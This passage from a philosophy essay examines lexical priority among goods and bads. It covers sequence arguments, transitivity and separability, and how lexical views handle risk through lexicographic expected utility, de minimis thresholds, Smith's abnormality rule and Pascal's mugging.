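If we chain these trades together, we exchange three seconds of torment for two lots of two seconds, then for six lots of one second, then for 6,000 stubbed toes. The last exchange fails because six seconds of torment together are worse than any number of stubbed toes, even though a thousand stubbed toes are worse than one second on its own. The first premise of the sequence argument holds for each single item in the series, but the argument works only if it also holds for larger amounts.

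Some lexical priority between neighbours still remains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove that if the first item in a complete and transitive ranking has even weak priority over the last, some item must have weak priority over its neighbour. In the example, one second of torment has weak priority over a stubbed toe. If the steps are very small, the two neighbours are almost alike, yet enough of one is still worse than any amount of the other. *Millian Superiorities* describes such breaks as unavoidable but less drastic than others had suggested.

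Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that a lexical break could be hard to accept between pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, but easier to accept if welfare includes things like achievement. This is awkward for suffering-focused writers, because their thresholds usually concern the intensity of suffering.

The example also violates separability. If we replace the six seconds of torment with stubbed toes one second at a time, the outcome ends up better, so at least one replacement must have improved it. Yet the same replacement makes things worse when there is only one second of torment. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) shows that this is ruled out even by the modest condition that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Like separability, this condition turns weak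 priority into strong priority in a complete and transitive ranking, so some item in the series must have strong priority over its neighbour.

This condition is easier to reject within a single life. A third second of torment may be worse because the person has already endured two. Vinding also imagines three methods of torture that are unbearable when combined, although enough stubbed toes could outweigh any one of them. Pains in different people do not interact like this, so the reply is much less convincing against the dust-speck version.

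### Letting minor bads count for less and less

A theory can produce the same pattern across different people by letting each additional minor bad count for less, like the headaches scored earlier at 1, a half, a quarter and so on. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example about goods in which each further instance adds half as much value as the one before, and their numbers work equally well for bads.

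| Bad | One instance | Two instances | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One severe bad, at 5, is worse than any number of mild ones, whose total badness never exceeds 4. But three moderate bads, at 5.25, are worse than one severe bad, and three mild bads, at 3.5, are worse than one moderate bad. The priority between neighbours is therefore weak rather than strong, because it takes two instances of a bad, not one, to be worse than any number of the next milder bad.

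The drawback, as Smith pointed out, is that a person's headache matters less because other people have headaches. Vinding suggests that this discount could apply only in comparisons with more intense suffering. Among headaches alone, twice as many would be twice as bad. But many headaches do not add up to a more intense pain, so their total badness could level off when we compare them with torture. This is an improvement, but in a choice between relieving headaches and relieving something worse, the weight of each headache would still depend on how many others there were.

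### Vagueness and degrees of truth

Other replies deny that every comparison in the series has a precise answer. Losing one hair never seems to make someone bald, even though losing all of them does. Mozaffar Qizilbash has suggested that value comparisons can be vague in a similar way, in which case there may be no fact about exactly where lexical priority begins. Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz object, according to Thornley, that this doesn't solve the problem. Even if the location of the threshold is indeterminate, the view still implies, implausibly, that there is a lexical difference between some pair of nearly identical neighbours.

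Parfit responded to a similar argument for the Repugnant Conclusion by allowing imprecise comparisons. Hajek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop this response, arguing that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before them. Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. For example, there could be 100 reasonable ways of weighing quality of life against numbers of people, each with its lexical threshold at a different one of 100 steps. Each step would then be an improvement according to 99 of them, but none of them would rank the last population above the first.

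*Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson, 2021) uses logics in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Vinding gives a toy model of how this could help answer sequence arguments. S0 is extreme suffering, S100 is mild discomfort, and there are 100 small steps between them, with each state lexically worse than the next to degree 0.01. If the degrees add up, S0 is lexically worse than S10 to degree 0.1 and than S100 to degree 1. Extreme suffering then has full lexical priority over mild discomfort, even though no single step contributes more than 0.01.

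Whether a sequence argument still works depends on how we extend transitivity to degrees of truth. On a strong version, "A is at least as bad as C" must be at least as true as the less true of "A is at least as bad as B" and "B is at least as bad as C". If 100 comparisons in a chain are each true to degree 0.99, the conclusion is then true to at least degree 0.99. A weaker version lets the shortfalls from full truth add up, so two such comparisons guarantee the conclusion only to degree 0.98, and 100 guarantee nothing.

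Knutsson proves that several strong versions of transitivity, together with a form of completeness, make sequence arguments valid, while weaker versions do not. Almost all of the strong versions seem problematic to Knutsson, but a few might be acceptable, and those still make the arguments valid. Defenders of lexical priority therefore have to argue for a particular version of transitivity as well as for degrees of truth.

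They also have to explain how to act on such degrees. If S0 is lexically worse than S50 to degree 0.5, it is unclear whether to prevent one case of S0 or a billion cases of S50.

### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Temkin argue that the sequences are evidence against transitivity itself. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) describes a series that begins with excruciating agony and doubles the duration at each step while slightly reducing the intensity. It ends with 2^25 (about 34 million) years of pain as mild as a hangnail. Each experience seems worse than the one before, but the hangnail does not seem worse than the agony. If transitivity fails, all these judgments can be true.

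The drawback is that preferences can then form a cycle. Someone facing 34 million years of a hangnail would pay a little to have half as many years of slightly sharper pain instead, and would keep paying for similar trades until only the short period of agony remained. If they also judged the agony worse than the hangnail, they would pay once more to return to the hangnail, ending up with the same pain as at the start and less money.

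*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* adds good experiences to the series and argues that opponents of transitivity must then rank something good below something that isn't good. Rejecting transitivity is also an odd way to defend a lexical theory, because the dictionary order is transitive. Someone who rejects it can keep the judgment about torture but must give up the theory that was supposed to explain that judgment.

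### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley sets out a dilemma for views that combine lexical priority between whole lives with transitivity and separability. Small changes, such as an extra second of pain, can produce a series of lives, each slightly worse than the last, that runs from wonderful to barely worth living. If wonderful lives have lexical priority over barely worthwhile ones, the series must contain two neighbouring lives such that no number of lives like the worse one is better than a single life like the better one.

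If the ranking of populations is complete, lexicality implies that some single life is better than any number of lives that differ from it only by perhaps one extra second of pain. Some lexicalists reply that the extra second could be when a life loses its last higher good, such as autonomy, and so becomes much worse. Thornley thinks this reply does not solve the problem, because the lives are still nearly identical.

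If the ranking leaves some options incomparable, as Nebel's does, lexicalists can say that enough of the slightly worse lives are incomparable with the single better one. But then adding more of the worse lives can never make them better than that one life. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between working 40 hours a week and working 39 hours and 59 minutes. At the same salary, the longer week is worse. A raise for the longer week might make the two contracts incomparable, but a large enough raise would make the longer week better.

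Archimedeans face a matching dilemma because they accept that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. Adding seconds of pain to a turbulent life whose highs barely outweigh its lows eventually makes it bad. If the ranking is complete, one extra second must turn a good life into one that is not good, and any number of lives without that second is better than any number of lives with it.

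Archimedeans can avoid this sharp line by saying that some lives in the middle are neither good nor bad, and that adding one makes a population incomparable with the original. Thornley shows that this has a strange consequence if slight changes generally preserve incomparability. For any heaven and any hell, some number of these in-between lives is no worse than the heaven and no better than the hell. The argument starts with a group of in-between lives, which is incomparable with an empty world. We then improve the lives slightly, one at a time, adding in-between lives to the empty world whenever needed to keep the two sides incomparable. The first group can eventually become better than any heaven we choose, yet remain incomparable with a large enough number of in-between lives. If we make the lives worse instead, the group can likewise become worse than any hell while remaining incomparable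 with enough in-between lives.

Thornley concludes that the lexical dilemma gives us little reason to become Archimedeans. However, a sharp line matters less on an Archimedean view. If the line falls between lives worth 0.001 and −0.001, putting one life on the wrong side changes the total by only 0.002. Under strong lexicality, the same mistake could outweigh any amount of lower value and so reverse the ranking of two enormous populations.

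## What does lexical priority recommend when outcomes are uncertain?

The sequence arguments compare outcomes that are certain. Real choices are rarely like that, because almost anything we do carries some small chance of causing a death or extreme suffering. Anyone who gives one bad lexical priority over another must therefore decide how much priority to give a chance of the higher bad.

### Infinite disvalue

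The simplest way to fit lexical priority into expected utility theory is to keep a single number for each outcome and give the higher bad infinite disvalue. If a headache has a disvalue of 1 and a death has infinite disvalue, no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

Smith uses the case of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment to show why this fails. Three drugs would cure the disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the safest one. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so giving any of the drugs, or none, has an expected utility of minus infinity. Expected utility theory permits every option that ties for best, so the doctor may do anything, including letting the patient die.

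Infinite disvalue causes trouble even without uncertainty. Two deaths would be no worse than one, because doubling infinity doesn't make it any larger.

### Lexicographic expected utility

Lexicographic expected utility, which compares lists of expected values in dictionary order, avoids both problems. For example, a death could have the value (−1, 0) and a headache the value (0, −1).

| Option | Chance of death | Expected utility with infinite disvalue | Lexicographic expected utility |
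|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |
| Riskiest drug | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Middle drug | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Safest drug | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The safest drug now comes out best, and two deaths, at (−2, 0), are worse than one.

But suppose a friend has a headache, and a short drive to buy painkillers has a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and leaving the friend in pain scores (0, −1). Zero is greater than −0.00000001, so under lexical priority we must not drive, even if the painkillers could cure a billion headaches. Most people would drive without hesitation, so this verdict is a practical drawback of giving up the continuity axiom.

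Even if staying at home is also slightly dangerous, we should choose the option with the smaller chance of death, and the headache matters only if the chances are exactly equal. They almost never will be, which is the problem Rawls warned about when the top-ranked principle has no natural limit.

### Huemer's three options

The difficulty is not specific to one decision rule. Huemer considers an action that would certainly produce a large amount of a lower good but has some probability of sacrificing a higher one. A lexical theory can treat that probability in three ways:

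- Any risk counts: if the probability is above zero, no amount of the lower good can justify the action.
- Only certainty counts: if the probability is below 100%, enough of the lower good can justify the action.
- A threshold: enough of the lower good can justify the action only if the probability is below some fixed level.

Huemer tests these options on Parfit's view that great art has priority over lesser goods. A donor can improve many barely worthwhile lives or pay to train artists, which might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece counts, all charitable money should go to art, because almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and pay. If only certainty counts, the priority of great art never affects a decision, because no donation is certain to produce great art.

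Some replies to the sequence arguments let each extra headache count for less, which can also make the priority of lives disappear under risk. On the earlier scores, a death counts as 2 and seven headaches total about 1.984. A 99% chance of a death counts as 1.98, so the seven headaches are worse.

A probability threshold, which seems the natural compromise, can give conflicting advice about the same money. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a donor with $20,000 meets two struggling artists who each need $10,000 to continue working. Each would have a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Considered separately, each gift falls below the threshold whether or not the donor makes the other, so the donor should give the money to the poor, where it would do more good. Considered together, the gifts have about a 17% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor should fund both artists.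 With bads, two risks that are acceptable separately can be forbidden together.

One response is to apply the threshold to everything a person or institution does, taken together. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Suppose that avoiding the punishment of an innocent person has lexical priority, the threshold is again 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%. After a million convictions just under that limit, the courts would expect to have punished about 100 innocent people, and the chance that they had punished at least one would be far above 10%.

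Another response limits the risk to any particular person. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in two ways, both of which would save many more lives than they take. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. No particular resident has more than a 10% chance of dying, so a 10% limit on individual risk allows destroying a city but not shooting the brother.

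Huemer recommends an Archimedean view instead. If a harm that is certain to occur gives us a reason of finite weight W to avoid an action, a probability p of that harm gives us a reason of weight p × W. Deaths can still matter far more than headaches, but a small enough chance of death matters less than a headache.

### Ignoring small risks

Defenders of lexical priority have mostly tried to find a workable threshold below which risks can be ignored. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) combines lexicographic expected utility with a rule for ignoring de minimis risks, which are risks small enough to leave out of a decision. The paper argues that the cut-off should be the one that would best protect the higher value if people followed it as a rule, so it varies with the stakes, the time available and people's ability to weigh evidence. For example, officials would probably protect the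 public less well if they investigated every far-fetched threat.

In Lee-Stronach's main example, an official must decide whether to raise a speed limit, and public safety has lexical priority over passengers' enjoyment. If the limit goes up, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would lose 1,000 units of safety. If it stays the same, pedestrians will probably be more complacent, with a 45% chance of carelessness that would lose 2 units. The expected loss is 1 unit if the limit is raised and 0.9 units if it is kept, so lexicographic expected utility favours keeping it. Under Lee-Stronach's rule, the official may ignore a possibility that is unlikely enough compared with the most likely alternative, which here means odds below 1 to 99. The official may therefore disregard the 0.1% chance and should raise the limit.

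In this example, ignoring small risks leads to a worse choice by the standard of the higher value itself. Keeping the limit is better for expected safety, and the official raises it only by ignoring the unlikely disaster that accounts for all the expected harm of doing so. The rule was meant to give the lower value some influence when the higher value was barely at risk. Lee-Stronach could defend the result here only by arguing that the rule does better across many decisions.

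Lee-Stronach replies that the conflict in cases like the two artists comes from describing one decision in two ways. Once we settle which possibilities matter, there is one calculation and one answer. The donor could treat the $20,000 as a single choice between funding both artists, one or neither. This removes the contradiction, but the answer still depends on how we group choices. A donor who met the artists on the same day would fund both, while one who met them a year apart might fund neither.

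Under Smith's decision rule, we remove every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then calculate lexicographic expected utility. The rule allows us to ignore these risks but doesn't require us to. With the threshold at 0.00000002, the drive to the pharmacy scores (0, 0), which beats the headache at (0, −1), so we may drive.

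(These figures need a small correction. Smith describes 0.00000001 as one in 10 million, but it is one in 100 million, and the threshold is one in 50 million. The next example therefore uses 100 million pills where Smith has 10 million.)

Suppose we have 100 million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. May we give one to a friend with a headache? If we count "the friend takes a poisoned pill" as a single outcome, its probability is one in 10 million, which is too high to ignore. If we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 100 million, and we may ignore all ten.

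If we group together only outcomes that are equally bad, making the pile more dangerous can make it permissible to hand over a pill. Suppose one poisoned pill would kill one person, another two people, another three, and so on. These outcomes differ in badness, so we would have to consider each separately and could ignore it because its probability is below the threshold. If we describe outcomes as finely as possible, the probability of each pill, including each painkiller, falls below the threshold, so we ignore everything that could happen and have nothing left to calculate.

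Lee-Stronach's odds-based rule avoids this last problem because the most likely outcome always stays in the calculation. But Smith shows that we can still change its recommendation by dividing outcomes more finely.

### Risk as abnormality

Smith's solution is to treat sufficiently abnormal risks as negligible and use probabilities only for the rest. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car killed someone on a short trip, we would look for a cause, such as failed brakes or a loss of consciousness. If someone picked a poisoned pill at random from the pile, no special explanation would be needed, because that pill was as likely to be picked as any other.

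Dividing an outcome into parts makes each part less probable, but at least one part stays exactly as abnormal as the whole, because Smith's rule is that "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of X and Y. At least one possible outcome is therefore always normal, so we can never ignore all of them. Smith also proves that the recommendations stop changing once we have described the outcomes finely enough.

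This treats the drive and the pills differently, as many people would want. But it forbids handing over a random pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned, while permitting a drive that is ten times as likely to kill someone, although a friend who cared only about staying alive would prefer the pill.

The rule for "X or Y" also means that two negligible risks remain negligible when we combine them, which avoids the conflict that Huemer found in probability thresholds. But the same holds for any number of risks, even when their combined probability is high. Suppose people make 100 million independent drives, each with a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one death is about 63%, but Smith's rule treats a death somewhere among them as just as negligible as a death on a single drive, so a transport authority could apparently ignore the combined risk.

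Smith acknowledges the general problem that a highly probable outcome can count as negligible, and leaves it unresolved. A stricter threshold when more is at stake would help in some cases, and the rule doesn't require anyone to ignore the risk. But a rule that lets an official disregard a probable death hardly gives lives the priority it was meant to protect.

### Pascal's Wager and Pascal's mugging

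Similar problems arise for anyone who assigns infinite value to something good. Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven has infinite expected value. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected that tossing a coin and betting on God only if it lands heads also has infinite expected value, since half of infinity is still infinity. Pascal's argument therefore gives us no reason to prefer betting outright to tossing the coin.

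Lists of finite numbers can rank betting on God outright above tossing a coin to decide whether to bet. Suppose salvation is worth 1 on the higher level and betting on God has a 1% chance of leading to it. Betting outright then scores 0.01 on that level, and tossing the coin scores 0.005. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, uses the same method to explain why a certainty of living Joseph Haydn's life is better than a 1% chance of Haydn's life and a 99% chance of an oyster's. But the method conflicts with Pascal's view that nothing can be added to an infinite reward, because it makes a reward of 2 better than a reward of 1.

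In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, the stakes are finite but enormous. In one version, a stranger asks for your money and promises a vast amount of good in return. Suppose the chance that the stranger can deliver is one in 10^20, and the money would otherwise buy you one unit of pleasure. A promise of 10^21 units has an expected value of 10 units, so maximizing expected value means handing over the money. If you think the chance is even lower, the stranger can compensate by promising more.

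Lexical priority can make you less vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward that he is very unlikely to deliver. Suppose the stranger promises pleasure, and you could instead give the money to a charity, where it would have a one in a million chance of sparing someone extreme suffering. If preventing extreme suffering has lexical priority over pleasure, the donation is better however much pleasure the stranger promises.

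However, you become easier to mug if the stranger promises a good of the higher kind. If you would otherwise spend the money on pleasure, the stranger only has to promise to spare one person extreme suffering, because a one in 10^20 chance of that outweighs any amount of pleasure. If you would otherwise give the money to the charity, the stranger has to promise to spare more than 10^14 people, but they can always name a larger number. Lexicographic expected utility still multiplies probabilities by amounts within each level, so the original problem remains within the higher level.

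Bergman accepts that any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering, however small, takes priority over any amount of happiness. On this view, a very small chance of catastrophic suffering is radically different from no chance at all. Bergman adds that this preference is consistent, and that nobody could exploit it through a series of trades, as they could with cyclical preferences. This is a fair defence against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't make the mugger's offer any less attractive to someone who holds the view.

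### Arrhenius's theorem under risk

Lexical totalism avoids Arrhenius's impossibility theorems by denying that a series of slight losses of welfare can lead from an excellent life to a bad one. Thornley blocks this response by dividing the risk of a loss, rather than the loss itself, into small steps.

One of Arrhenius's conditions, Non-Elitism, implies that we can make up for a slight loss to a better-off person by raising enough worse-off people to the level that person falls to. Suppose one person has an autonomous life at (1, 0), and many others have lives of simple pleasure at (0, 49). Lexical totalists can deny that raising any number of the others to (0, 50) would make up for the first person's fall to (0, 50), because losing autonomy is not a slight loss.

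Thornley's weaker condition concerns only a tiny increase in the risk of that fall, perhaps 10^−100. If you had tossed a coin a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, and it had a 10^−100 chance of landing heads each time, your chance of ever seeing heads would be below 10^−73. It seems that we could make up for such a small extra risk by improving the lives of some number m of other people. The argument then runs as follows:

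1. Raise the first person's risk of losing autonomy by 10^−100, and raise m people from (0, 49) to (0, 50). The result is at least as good as before.
2. Do the same again with another m people. The condition applies whatever risk the first person already faces, so the result is again at least as good.
3. After 10^100 repetitions, the first person is certain to lose autonomy, and 10^100 × m people have slightly more pleasure.
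4. By transitivity, this is at least as good as the starting point.

Lexical totalists denied this conclusion. Thornley weakens another of Arrhenius's conditions in the same way and shows that no transitive ranking of risky prospects can satisfy both weakened conditions and the other three conditions in Arrhenius's sixth theorem.

Under lexical totalism with lexicographic expected utility, the argument fails at step 1. The extra risk subtracts 10^−100 from the first number and the benefits add m to the second, so the change makes things worse however large m is. Ignoring de minimis risks would permit the earliest steps, but not a tiny increase from 30%, since neither the original risk nor the new one is negligible.

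This is a sequence argument in which the steps are probabilities. A lexicalist can answer the earlier sequences by saying that autonomy is all-or-nothing, so one step involves a large loss. That reply doesn't work here, because even if autonomy is all-or-nothing, we can make an increase in risk as small as we like. Lexical totalists can still reject step 1 consistently, but only if they hold that no benefit to any number of people could justify adding 10^−100 to one person's risk.

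### Lexical priority in practice

Some people give extreme suffering priority in practice without accepting lexicality in theory. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes a view on which enough mild suffering would be worse than one case of the most extreme suffering, but the amount required could not physically exist in the part of the universe we can affect. On a weaker version, the future is likely to contain so much extreme suffering that no physically possible amount of mild suffering would be worse than all of it together.

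Views of the first kind give every bad a finite disvalue, so they can satisfy the continuity axiom. But they don't necessarily give more sensible advice about everyday risks. If one case of extreme suffering is as bad as 10^40 headaches, a one in 100 million chance of causing it is as bad as 10^32 headaches, so driving to the pharmacy to cure one headache would still be wrong if the drive carried that chance.

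Critics also object that people with lexical views would ignore mild suffering. Vinding replies that such people would still have reason to relieve it when they had no idea how their choice would affect extreme suffering. Relieving minor pains may also strengthen a habit of caring about suffering, and ignoring them could make people indifferent to worse pain.

Vinding's more important reply is that suffering that looks mild may actually be severe. Severe depression can be hard to see from the outside, and patients who wake in agony during surgery may appear unconscious. We know even less about the experiences of fish and insects. If a being that seems mildly uncomfortable has some chance of suffering extremely, a lexical view gives us a strong reason to help it. Because that chance can rise gradually from one being to the next, practical priorities can change gradually too, even if the theory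 has a sharp threshold.

Vinding illustrates this with a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. Beings in both groups live equally long and experience their worst suffering equally often. The expected number of beings capable of extreme suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so we should help the small beings. Someone who rounded 10% down to zero and 51% up to certainty would choose the larger ones. Vinding adds that such calculations shouldn't be our only guide, because the probabilities may be unreliable.

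This is a good reason not to dismiss beings whose suffering looks mild, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. It justifies relieving a headache only because the headache might be something much worse, or relieving it might help prevent something much worse. If we were sure it was only a headache, even a tiny difference in the risk of extreme suffering would still take priority over relieving it.
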